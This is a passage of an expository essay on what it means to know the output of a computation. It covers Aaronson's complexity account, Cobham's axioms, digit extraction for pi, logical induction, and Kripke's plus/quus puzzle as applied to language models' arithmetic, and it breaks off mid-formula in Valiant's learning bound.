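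Under Aaronson's standard, a proof of Cramér's conjecture would make the next prime "known" before anyone had computed its digits, which is slightly odd. The prime would count as known even though the proof would still allow for quadrillions of candidates with 41 million digits each, because the standard concerns how the work grows, not how long it takes.

### Fast and slow growth

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the steps. Counting up to an n-digit number takes up to 10ⁿ steps, so each extra digit multiplies that maximum by ten. Complexity theorists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps is at most some polynomial in the length of the input, and inefficient if it grows exponentially.

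Factoring seems to be much harder than multiplying. Multiplying two 130-digit numbers takes 130² = 16,900 single-digit multiplications, plus some adding, which a patient person could finish by hand. The largest number factored in a well-known series of challenge numbers, each the product of two large primes, has 260 digits. Eric Lu announced its factorization in September 2026, according to *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026). The best method that Aaronson cites takes about 2^(∛n) steps to factor an n-digit number, which grows more slowly than an exponential in n but faster than any polynomial.

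Aaronson draws the line between polynomial and exponential growth because other distinctions are too fine or too coarse. The difference between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on technology and on details of the machine. The difference between finitely and infinitely many steps ignores distinctions that people care about, such as the one between finding a solution and checking it. Kurt Gödel had already recognized the second problem in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. A computer can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking every string of up to n symbols, so there is a rule that always gives the answer. But for n = 1000 there are at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and the universe would run down before the computer finished.

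The line between efficient and inefficient methods is not perfect. A method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, though the first is far faster on any input of realistic size. Aaronson defends the line by arguing that such running times rarely come up.

### From single questions to families of questions

Aaronson applies the distinction to a puzzle from Stalnaker. If asked whether 43 × 37 is 1591, most people can soon say yes, perhaps because (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1600 − 9. If asked for the prime factors of 1591, most people need a search, and trying the primes in order fails eleven times before reaching 37. Yet both answers say that 43 and 37 are the factors. The puzzle is whether a person who can give only the first answer knows the prime factors of 1591.

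Aaronson looks at what the person knows how to do, rather than classing each fact as either known or unknown. When we ask "Do you know Spanish?" or "Do you know the rules of bridge?", we are asking about an ability to handle a very large range of cases, and he suggests adding that she must be able to do so in a reasonable time. "Is 43 × 37 = 1591?" belongs to the infinite family of questions "Is a × b = c?", and she has a fast method for all of them. "What are the prime factors of 1591?" belongs to the family "What are the prime factors of c?", and she has no fast method for these. She can have one method without the other, with no contradiction.

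This also reasonably describes a four-year-old who has never heard that addition is commutative. She won't try to make a stack of books higher by reordering it. Aaronson suggests that she has something like an algorithm that answers "true" to every statement of the form x + y = y + x, for particular numbers, without examining the numbers. She lacks the explicit knowledge because she can't yet handle the general statement that x + y = y + x for all x and y.

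One might worry that omniscience will return in a new form. If someone who can quickly compute f(x) and g(x) can also quickly compute f(x) + g(x) and f(g(x)), then repeating such steps might eventually give her the power to compute everything. Alan Cobham's work of 1965 shows that this need not happen. Aaronson presents a version of Cobham's axioms, which generate the functions that count as efficiently computable:

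- The starting functions include every constant, every function that is zero except at finitely many inputs, addition, multiplication, and simple operations on binary digits, such as reading or flipping one.
- Given two functions on the list, one may pair their outputs or feed the output of one into the other.
- Given a function on the list whose output never has more binary digits than its input, one may apply it repeatedly. The number of repetitions is about the number of binary digits in a counter k, and not k itself.
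- One further starting function turns a number with n binary digits into one with about n² of them, which makes larger counters available.

With k = 1,000,000, the repetition rule applies a function only 19 times, because halving 1,000,000 19 times, ignoring remainders, gives 1. The last axiom allows longer runs by producing longer numbers. It turns a number with 20 binary digits into one with about 400, and a second use gives one with about 160,000. But for any fixed definition, the length of the run is still bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input. Exponentiation is not on the list because its output can be exponentially longer than its input. For example, 7 to the power 1,000,000 has 845,099 digits, though the exponent has only seven.

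These axioms generate exactly the functions that a computer can work out in polynomial time. So a theorist can credit an agent with everything that follows from the axioms, as the standard theory credits her with everything that follows from what she knows, without implying that she can compute everything. For example, computer scientists have proved that no polynomial-time method can play perfect chess on boards of every size n × n, so an agent whose abilities go no further than Cobham's axioms doesn't know how to do it.

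The axioms look a little contrived, since the limit on repetition and the function that squares the length seem to build polynomial time into them. Aaronson concedes this, but points out that Leivant, and separately Bellantoni and Cook, arrived at the same class of functions in the 1990s without these devices.

### Aaronson's objections to his own proposal

If an agent already knows how to compute every function in Cobham's class, she seems to have no fast algorithms left to learn. But consider the function Maya's program computes. Her colleague's shortcut is fast, so the function is in Cobham's class and the idealised agent can compute f(1,000,000). Maya has only her step-by-step method. Aaronson replies that a person may have a latent ability to compute a function without knowing that she has it. She may not know a suitable algorithm, or she may know one without realising that it computes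 this function, like the clerk who gives the last digits of powers of seven without knowing that powers are involved.

That reply requires a further theory of how people know algorithms, and the problem of omniscience could return there. Aaronson still thinks it is progress, because it explains some ignorance without depending on what the agent has overlooked. Perhaps nobody can give the factors of a very large number because no fast method for finding them exists. This explanation rests on a conjecture, because no fast method for ordinary computers is publicly known, but nobody has proved that one is impossible. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has not changed that. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) gives "nothing at all" as the short answer to what the proof meant for encryption.

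A harder problem is that every question belongs to many families. For example, "Is 432,150 composite?" (is it a product of smaller whole numbers?) belongs to the family "Is N composite?", which people find very hard for large N. But it also belongs to "Is N composite, where N ends in 0?", which is easy, because every such number is a multiple of 10. Whether a person knows the answer seems to depend on whether she notices the zero. Aaronson concludes that it depends on whether she recognises the question as belonging to some family for which she has a fast method. This fits his observation that people agree at once that 83,190 is composite but may take a while to remember that 91 is, even though they have probably come across that fact before.

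The same goes for 1591. Someone who notices that it is 40² − 3² can immediately write down its factors, 37 and 43, even though she has no fast method for factoring in general. But recognising that a question belongs to a family means knowing a fact about that one question. Aaronson set out to explain knowledge of single facts by the ability to answer families of questions, and here he has to assume knowledge of a single fact to explain which ability applies. He describes the cases correctly but doesn't explain how to account for this recognition.

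Finite questions raise a different problem. Cobham's axioms explain why an agent can't play perfect chess on an n × n board for every n, but real chess has an 8 × 8 board. Perfect play there would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a fixed number, and any fixed number is below some polynomial. So the axioms don't strictly explain why someone who knows the rules of chess can't play it perfectly. Aaronson gives complexity theorists' usual answer, that arguments about growth could be irrelevant to the sizes that matter but in practice seldom are. He would accept them as explanations until someone shows otherwise.

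This is a weakness for anyone interested in a particular output. Cobham's first axiom counts every function that is zero except at finitely many inputs as efficiently computable. That includes a function that gives the first million digits of pi and then zeros, because a finite table is enough to compute it. The axioms can therefore only help explain why a student doesn't know how to find the nth digit for arbitrarily large n, not why she doesn't know the millionth.

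Aaronson does not claim to have solved the problem of omniscience. He compares the situation to physics, where researchers may understand a phenomenon only in an extreme case, as they do with gravitational entropy in black holes. Here, the extreme case is questions that grow without limit.

### The last digit of a power of seven

The last digit of 7 to the power n is an easy function by this standard. Its values repeat every four steps, so the clerk's rule uses only the remainder when n is divided by 4. For n = 10³⁰, a number of 31 digits, the remainder is 0 and the answer is 1. Making n longer adds almost no work, so anyone who has this rule can give the output for any n that she can read.

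Someone who hasn't noticed the pattern can also work quickly, by squaring repeatedly and keeping only the last digit each time. Starting from 7, squaring gives 49, so she keeps 9. Squaring 9 gives 81, so the last digit of 7⁴ is 1, and the last digit of 7⁸ is also 1. Since 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, the last digit of 7¹³ is that of 1 × 1 × 7, which is 7. Each extra digit in n requires three or four more squarings. The student who multiplies by seven n times is much slower, because each extra digit in n makes her work about ten times as long. All three rules have the same table, but only the two fast ones give knowledge of the outputs in Aaronson's sense.

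### The cost of a digit of pi

The obvious way to find the nth digit of pi is to compute all the digits up to it, which takes at least n steps because there are n digits to write down. Until 1995, mathematicians thought that isolating a distant digit was either impossible or as hard as computing everything before it, according to Plouffe (1996), in *On the computation of the nth decimal digit of various transcendental numbers*. Then David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe discovered a formula that makes it possible to skip the earlier digits:

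π = Σ (1/16^i) · (4/(8i + 1) − 2/(8i + 4) − 1/(8i + 5) − 1/(8i + 6)), summed over i = 0, 1, 2, …

The first term is 4 − 1/2 − 1/5 − 1/6, or about 3.1333. Adding the second gives about 3.1414, and adding the third gives about 3.14159.

The formula gives digits in base 16 because its terms contain powers of 16. *Distant decimals of π* (Bertot, Rideau and Théry, 2017) explains how to extract a single digit. Multiplying pi by 16 to the power n − 1 moves the nth digit to the first place after the point, so everything before the point can be dropped. Each early term of the sum becomes a large power of 16 divided by a small number, and its fractional part depends only on the remainder. For example, 16⁵ is 1,048,576, which leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 9, so the fractional part of 16⁵/9 is 4/9. Repeated squaring finds such remainders without writing out the large power, just as it finds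 the last digit of a power of seven, which is a remainder on division by 10. The later terms shrink so fast that a few of them are enough.

This method saves a lot of memory, but it still needs about n terms to compute the nth digit. Bertot and colleagues ran it inside Coq, a program for checking proofs, using four processor cores. The millionth base-16 digit, which is 2, took 25 seconds, and the billionth, which is 8, took 19 hours. Going a thousand times further out took about 2,700 times as long, even though 1,000,000,000 is only three digits longer to write than 1,000,000.

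Their program returns a digit if low and high estimates of the sum agree on it, and otherwise returns nothing. They proved that any digit it returns is correct, which makes it a sound algorithm under the algorithmic account of knowledge. They note that a program that never returned anything would also satisfy this theorem.

Individual decimal digits of π are harder to compute. Plouffe's 1996 method needs so little memory that a small pocket calculator could in principle reach the millionth digit, but the number of steps to reach the nth digit grows as n³(log n)³. Fabrice Bellard reduced this to about n² in 1997. MathWorld's *Pi Digits* also gives a formula, published by Plouffe in 2022, that expresses the nth decimal digit directly using Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence of fractions. But the Bernoulli number it requires has more than n digits once n is large, so the formula takes a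 long time to evaluate even though it is short. Similarly, the phrase "the first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1" specifies a number without giving a quick way to compute it.

All these methods take at least about n steps, which is exponential in the number of digits in n. By Aaronson's standard, a person who understands them knows how to compute the digits of pi but does not know the nth digit for every n. As with the primes, that conclusion depends on the state of mathematics, since Plouffe had neither found a faster algorithm nor proved that none exists.

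The longest computation of π so far reached 314 trillion decimal digits at the end of 2025. *Can π generate itself?* (Razeto and Rossi, 2026) reports that it ran for about 102 days on one server and that the published digits fill more than 130 terabytes. The computation averaged about 36 million digits per second. At that rate, reaching position 10³⁰ would take about 900 trillion years, whereas the last digit of 7 to the power 10³⁰ can be worked out in moments.

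### Which time limit applies to a language model?

Whether someone can work out an output quickly also depends on which tools she may use. Aaronson observes in a footnote that a person could laboriously run many fast algorithms with pencil and paper, and asks why that should be legitimate if using a computer is not. Ordinary usage doesn't settle this. Most people would say that a student with a laptop can find out the millionth digit of pi, not that she knows it. Yet mathematicians call 2^136279841 − 1 a known prime, though nobody has memorized its 41 million digits.

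The limit for a language model could be set in at least three ways. The strictest is a single forward pass, in which the number of sequential steps hardly depends on the question. The difference between polynomial and exponential growth therefore matters little within a pass, and the test is whether a particular computation fits in those steps. The twelve divisions that factor 1591 might fit, and so might the clerk's remainder rule.

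Written reasoning is closer to working with pencil and paper, and it is limited by how much text the model may produce. Factoring 1591 takes a few lines. Computing the millionth base-16 digit of pi would take about a million terms with several calculations in each, so the model would have to write tens of millions of tokens and could make a mistake in any of them.

If the model is allowed to run the code it writes, the limit is the computer's time and memory. A short program finds the millionth decimal digit of pi within seconds. So whether a model can work out this digit quickly enough, and in that sense "knows" it, can depend entirely on whether the developer lets it run code. Someone who gives the model a task and a computer has reason to apply the computer's limit, although the first limit is more relevant to someone who needs an immediate reply.

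The choice of rule still matters when a model has an interpreter. Asked for the last digit of 7 to the power 10³⁰, a model might write a program that multiplies the power out in full, but the result would have more than 8 × 10²⁹ digits, and no computer could store it. A program that finds the digit from the remainder when 10³⁰ is divided by 4 prints 1 at once.

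## What should a reasoner believe about an output it has not computed?

Maya has never run her program for a million steps, but she may still need an opinion about the result, perhaps because a colleague has offered her a bet on it. Her uncertainty differs from uncertainty about a coin toss. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose algorithm someone knows but whose output they don't. If the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, only evidence about the coin will help. If the computer reports whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, they can find the answer by thinking, without observing anything new.

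A reasoner has logical uncertainty about a statement when logic or arithmetic already settles whether it is true, but the reasoner has not worked out the answer. Mathematicians are in this position when they have evidence for a conjecture but no proof. Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture after Yitang Zhang proved a related result about gaps between primes.

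### Why a coherent reasoner has no doubts

Probabilities are the usual way to represent degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives three axioms for probabilities of sentences. No probability is below 0, every logical truth has probability 1, and if two sentences are logically incompatible, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. Probabilities that obey these axioms are called coherent.

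If A implies B, the probability axioms imply that B is at least as probable as A, because the probability of B is the probability of A plus the probability of "B and not A". The definition D of Maya's program implies that f(1,000,000) is 30, because a record of the run is a proof of this from D. Maya has read the program and is certain of D, so coherence requires her to be certain that the output is 30 and to give the other 99 candidates probability 0. Likewise, anyone who is certain of the definition of a program that stops must give probability 1 to its actual output, whether or not she has computed it.

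Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the axioms by treating a probability as a price. Someone who gives a statement a probability of 20% should be willing to buy or sell, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. If her probabilities are incoherent, a bookie can offer her a "Dutch book", a set of bets at her own prices that together guarantee her a loss.

Suppose Maya prices a ticket on each of the hundred possible outputs at 1 cent, and the winning ticket pays $1. A bookie who has run the program knows the output is 30, so he buys that ticket. Maya's loss counts as sure because the arithmetic could not have come out differently. As Garrabrant and colleagues recount, Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard is implausibly strong, because the bookie only needs to know one logical fact that the other person doesn't.

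Now suppose Maya prices the tickets at 2 cents each. A bookie who knows only that the program ends on exactly one of the hundred numbers can sell her the full set for $2 and pay back $1. She could have avoided this loss without running the program. A theory for reasoners with limited time should rule out the 2-cent prices and allow the 1-cent ones.

### Coherence for people who are still thinking

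The British statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that coherence requires logical omniscience, and proposed a weaker condition for limited reasoners. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) discusses a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the standard theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Hacking's remedy was to require B to be at least as probable as A only once the person has proved that A implies B.

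Haim Gaifman addressed this problem in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He required an agent's probabilities to be coherent only within a limited set of sentences, and only with respect to the deductions the agent has the resources to make.

On these views, Maya's probabilities can reasonably change while she sits at her desk. At first she might give each of the hundred candidates 1/100. Once she rules out the final digits that a square plus one can't have, the remaining sixty get 1/60 each. If she discovers her colleague's six-step cycle, she is left with six values at 1/6 each, and she can then use his remainder rule to become certain of 30.

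But these replies mostly explain when a constraint starts to apply. Before Maya has proved anything about the output, she could give 47 a probability of 70% and split the rest among the other candidates without violating any constraint she has discovered. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about proposals that relax the rule until someone has proved the implication. A theory should also explain why 70% would be a poor choice.

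### Scoring forecasts of digits

Suppose forecasters have to say how likely each of the ten digits is at many positions in pi, with no time to calculate. Leila gives every digit 10%. Tom always gives 90% to 7 and splits the remaining 10% equally among the other nine.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the sum of the squared differences between each digit's probability and its outcome, which is 1 if that digit comes up and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Leila always scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90. Tom scores about 0.01 when the digit is a 7 and about 1.79 when it isn't, so he would have to be right half the time to match her. The first thousand decimals of pi contain 95 sevens, so his average over them is about 1.62.

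If all ten digits come up equally often, with no pattern a forecaster can use, the average score is 0.8 plus the sum of the squares of the ten probabilities the forecaster assigns. That sum is smallest when the probabilities are equal, so nobody can improve on Leila's 10% by favoring some digits.

Unlike the digits of pi, the last digit of 7 to the power n is always 7, 9, 3 or 1. The table compares four forecasts on both functions, assuming that the digits of pi behave as described.

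| Forecast | Average score for digits of pi | Average score for last digits of 7ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every digit | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% for 7, the rest shared equally | 1.61 | 1.34 |
| 25% each for 7, 9, 3 and 1 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 100% for the digit that the remainder rule gives for n | 1.80 | 0 |

Giving each digit a 10% chance of being the last digit of 7^n is a mistake, since it puts 60% of the probability on digits that never occur. Giving 25% to each of the four possible digits is better, but anyone who can divide n by 4 can be certain, because the remainder determines the last digit.

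Checking Leila's calibration, the match between her stated confidence and the share of her answers that are right, would not necessarily reveal the mistake. For each n, she gives 10% to each of ten statements of the form "the last digit is d", and exactly one of them is true. So 10% of the statements she gives 10% are true, and by this count she is perfectly calibrated. The mistake shows up only in a narrower group of statements, such as "the last digit of 7ⁿ is a 4", which are never true.

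A probability of 10% is reasonable for pi because, without computing the digits, Leila cannot pick out positions where 7 is more or less likely than usual.

### The Benford test

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into a test for algorithms that uses the sequence 3↑3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 and so on. One arrow means raising to a power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat that operation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit.

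Every number in the sequence is a power of 3, which suggests how often the first digit should be 1. 3^k equals 10 to the power k × log₁₀ 3. The whole part of that exponent affects only the number of digits, so the first digit depends on the fractional part and is 1 when that part is below log₁₀ 2, about 0.301. Because log₁₀ 3 is irrational, the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as k grows, so about 30.1% of powers of 3 start with a 1. Six of the first twenty do, beginning with 19,683 and 177,147. This is an instance of Benford's law, which gives the first digit d a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

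An algorithm passes the test if it runs within a set time limit and the probability it gives to "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" (where n is the number of arrows) approaches log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%, as n grows. Each of these statements is either true or false, but 30.1% is a reasonable guess for someone who can't compute the number.

A program that always prints 0.30103 also passes, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out. They therefore defined a general test that covers every sequence of statements whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin. For a coin that lands "true" with probability p, the requirement is roughly this. Let a fast program that is k bits long pick out statements from the sequence. Among the first m that it picks, the share of true ones must differ from p by less than

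c · k · √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant for the whole sequence. Between m = 100 and m = 1,000,000 this margin shrinks by a factor of about 76. Real coin flips would almost certainly satisfy the condition for some c. For the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3, the paper assumes it.

To pass the general test, an algorithm must give probabilities that approach p on every sequence of this kind, and the paper presents one that does. Given a statement, the algorithm considers many candidate probabilities and uses short programs to sort statements into classes. For each class that contains the statement, it counts how many members a theorem prover has already proved or disproved. Other short programs test each candidate by picking out subclasses where the share of true statements may differ. The algorithm chooses the candidate whose worst test result is best.

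The paper left open whether any algorithm could pass the general test and also settle on coherent probabilities for all statements, including those that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

### A market in unproved statements

Garrabrant and a partly different team introduced logical induction the following year. It does both jobs at once, with its own definition of a coin-like sequence. It keeps the Dutch book argument but limits how much the bookie can compute.

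By day n, a theorem prover has published a finite list of theorems, for example all those with proofs of at most n characters. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A market prices shares in every sentence between $0 and $1, and each price serves as the reasoner's probability for that sentence.

Traders are programs that read the price history and place orders to buy and sell shares. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far. This consistency check uses only simple logical connectives such as "and" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its possible losses under these assignments never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains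 grow without limit. A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. Each further share earns a 50-cent profit, so the trader exploits the market.

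Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. In one of the paper's examples, the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true but don't settle which. A trader buys ten shares in one at 20 cents each and ten in the other at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the list includes "one or the other is true", the holdings are worth at least $10.

The paper gives an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. Each day, the algorithm considers more traders from a list of all efficient traders. It gives each trader limited budgets, gives less weight to traders further down the list, and combines their orders into those of a single large trader. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount.

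For suitable prices to exist, traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell at any other price, it would trade at every price. A trader that moves gradually from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does not trade.

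### What the prices are guaranteed to do

The probability of each sentence converges, and the final probabilities are coherent. Convergence alone isn't much of an achievement for provable sentences, since a reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 and switch to 1 whenever a proof appeared. Garrabrant and colleagues put more weight on how early the probabilities become accurate.

One of their examples is a program that always returns 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this in general. Its running time grows quickly, so the result for input n may arrive long after day n. Each statement "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, and running the program would prove it. The price of the nth statement on day n must approach $1. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the program to finish, collect $1 and start again,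 making at least 5 cents each time with little at risk. The prices therefore reflect the range of the outputs before anyone has computed them. The separate prices for 0, 1 and 2 also come to add up to about $1, even if nothing indicates which of the three is right.

Another theorem covers sequences with no pattern that an efficient trader can use. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. "Hard to predict" means that no efficient way of choosing positions, even one that uses the market's prices, finds an endless series of positions where the frequency of sevens differs from one in ten. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling shares at many positions, because they would pay out about 10 cents each on average. If it stayed at 5 cents, the trader could profit by buying.

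The formal version of this example needs positions that grow much faster than n. Fabrice Bellard's method finds the nth decimal digit of pi in about n² steps, so an efficient trader could compute that digit on day n. The paper therefore uses the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual definition, Ack(3, 3) is 61, but Ack(4, 4) has far too many digits to write out. The price of a bet on a seven at such a position stays near 10 cents until the theorem prover determines whether the digit is a seven, and eventually goes to $0 or $1.

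The same criterion rules out a price of 10 cents for powers of seven. Let the statement for day n be "the last digit of 7 to the power 10ⁿ is 1". From n = 2 onwards, 10ⁿ is a multiple of 4, so the statement is true. Its price must approach $1, because otherwise a trader using the remainder rule could keep buying cheap shares.

A logical inductor's prices can still be far from the share of statements that turn out to be true, even for long periods. The paper gives an example with runs of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 statements and so on, in which all the statements in a run are true if a certain hard-to-predict digit of pi is even, and false if it is odd. A price of 50 cents is right for each statement on its own, but after a run of a billion true statements, nearly all the statements priced at 50 cents have turned out to be true. If the share of true statements approaches a fixed value, the prices must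 match it in the long run.

### Limits

All these guarantees concern what happens eventually. Someone could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because changing prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. Maya wants a probability for one output today, but the criterion alone doesn't rule out any price for that ticket.

No algorithm can calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. If one could, we could test whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price was too low after the calculated day. An unprovable sentence would always fail this check eventually, because its price settles below $1. But no general method can decide which sentences are provable.

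Reasonable methods may also give different answers before a statement is proved. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) models fair bets on unproven mathematical statements and likewise considers traders with limited computational resources. He concludes that "semi-rigorous proofs", the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's term for arguments that stop short of certainty, would inherently be partly subjective.

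A logical inductor that sees more and more cases of "every output is 0, 1 or 2" doesn't become certain of the general statement if the axioms can't prove it. Its probability for the statement settles below 1, even though its probability for each new case approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method can always become certain of true general statements in this way and also have coherent probabilities in the limit. Researchers are still studying such restrictions. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), for example, presents results on the limits of computable inductive logics.

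The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because each day it must handle a growing collection of traders and search for prices at which their combined trades cannot profit. Its inventors describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and they compare it to idealised theories of prediction that have inspired usable methods. It also cannot select which questions to work on, so Maya could not direct it to focus on f(1,000,000).

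## Can correct outputs show that a model has the rule, or must one look inside?

Maya knows which rule her program follows because she has read the code. Nobody wrote the rule that a language model uses to add, so people usually judge the model by its answers. A model that has added ten thousand pairs of numbers correctly will probably add the next pair correctly. But a finite list of outputs always fits more than one rule, just as two formulas fitted 1, 3, 6, 10, 15. Saul Kripke drew a more radical conclusion from this in his 1982 book about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

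### Plus and quus

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) restates Kripke's example. A woman has added many numbers, but never one as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5.

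The argument has five steps:

1. She has done only finitely many additions, all with numbers below 57.
2. Plus and quus give the same output in all those cases, so her record fits both.
3. If she meant plus, some fact about her must make that true, and it must also justify answering 125.
4. Her past answers can't be that fact, because they fit quus equally well, and the sceptic argues that nothing else about her will do.
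5. So there is no fact that she meant plus, and nothing justifies 125 over 5.

Kripke's sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 but doubts that her word "plus" stands for addition. He claims that even someone who knew everything about her past would find nothing that settles what she meant. This differs from the usual worry about induction, which is how anyone can tell from past cases what the next one will be.

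She might reply that she never relied on examples, because she learned a procedure in which she counts out two heaps, pushes them together and counts the result. But she has also used the word "count" only finitely many times. Kripke suggests that she may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the two heaps had 57 or more things, in which case the answer is 5. Explaining one rule by another moves the problem to the second rule. The same difficulty could arise for someone who explains a network's outputs by a rule found inside it.

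### Dispositions, simplicity and practice

Some philosophers reply that she meant plus because she was already disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. Kripke objected that her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in during her lifetime, and that she is also disposed to make mistakes. If she often forgets to carry, her dispositions match a function that includes those errors, so on this account the errors would be correct answers. Barman and colleagues apply the reply to language models, which have dispositions about sums they have never been given, because a trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token in any context. But nothing guarantees that these probabilities favor the correct answer on inputs unlike the training data.

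Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus, which has an arbitrary exception at 57. Kripke answered that simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but it can't create the fact if there isn't one. Simplicity may also depend on vocabulary, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1955. In Aaronson's version, "grue" means green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means the reverse. People who have only these two words must mention a date to say that all emeralds are green. Similarly, let "quum" give 5 when both numbers are below 57 and the ordinary sum otherwise. People who start with quus and quum have to define plus as quus when both numbers are below 57 and quum otherwise, so for them plus is the function with an exception.

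Aaronson thinks this matters less than it seems. A speaker of the odd language can define "green" once and then reuse it, so the translation adds only a fixed amount to the length of any hypothesis, which is negligible for long ones. He concedes that it could matter for a short hypothesis, such as a prediction about emeralds. The choice between plus and quus is also between short hypotheses. He thinks the remaining puzzle, why green fits the world better than grue, is more about the world than about language.

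Kripke's own answer was that a community's practice settles which answers are correct. If the woman says 5, other people will correct her, and if she keeps saying it they will stop treating her as someone who can add. Barman and colleagues see two difficulties in applying this to language models. First, people hold a speaker to a rule by continuing to correct her, whereas a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments. Second, the practice determines that 125 is correct but doesn't explain what ability produces that answer.

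Fenoglio (2026) extends the community view in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that following a rule means having a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you. On this view, no test score could show that a model has such a place, however capable the model is, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. He may be right about what being answerable to a rule involves, but his account does not help an accountant predict which numbers a model will print, which is mainly what she needs to know to use it for bookkeeping.

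Barman and colleagues compare a model's training data to the woman's past additions. Testing the model on unfamiliar inputs only lengthens this finite record, so they want tests of whether a model can form a general rule and keep applying it as the inputs grow. They report that accuracy at addition collapses on sums longer than those in training.

Real models can also depart from addition in ways that resemble quus. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), language models that write a sum from left to right look only one digit ahead for a carry. For example, in 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit depends on whether the tens carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the units, two places from the first digit, carry as well. A rule that ignores the units when choosing the first digit would begin the answer with a 3. For random three-digit numbers, the tens add up to 9 in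 10% of cases and the units carry in 45%, so this rule would get the first digit wrong about 4.5% of the time, which a short test could easily miss.

### Could it be a table?

Quus is at least a rule, but a system might also give correct answers without one, by looking them up. Aaronson describes an extreme case, which he says the philosopher Ned Block and others had already noticed. People decide that someone they are talking to is conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, certainly less than 10²⁰ bits. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, together with what a certain person would say next. The table would be finite, so a computer could in principle give all of that person's replies by looking them up, and no conversation of limited length could rule this out.

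The size of the system can rule out a lookup table. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so the table would be far too big for the observable universe. Any program that holds such a conversation on a real computer must be more compact. Critics of the philosopher John Searle used this point against his argument that a program could converse perfectly without understanding anything. They accepted that a giant table would understand nothing, but argued that a compact program would need representations of concepts and an ability to reason. Aaronson finds this reply interesting but is reluctant to say that whether a program has a mind depends on its size.

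For arithmetic, the strength of the argument depends on the range of numbers. A model can't store the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. But there are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, and about half a million sums of two whole numbers totaling 1,000 or less. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, has about eight billion weights, or 16,000 for each of those half a million sums, so its size doesn't show that it uses a rule for them.

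Size also can't rule out quus. A program for quus needs only one more line than a program for plus, to check whether either number is 57 or more, and it runs just as fast.

### How many correct answers are enough?

A theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gives a more encouraging answer. Suppose a learner has a finite list of candidate functions, and the true function is one of them. The learner sees m random examples of inputs with their outputs and picks any candidate that fits them all. Call a candidate good if it gives the right output for at least a share 1 − ε of new inputs. As Aaronson explains, with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate that fits the examples is good, provided that m is at least

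(1/ε) · ln(N/δ),

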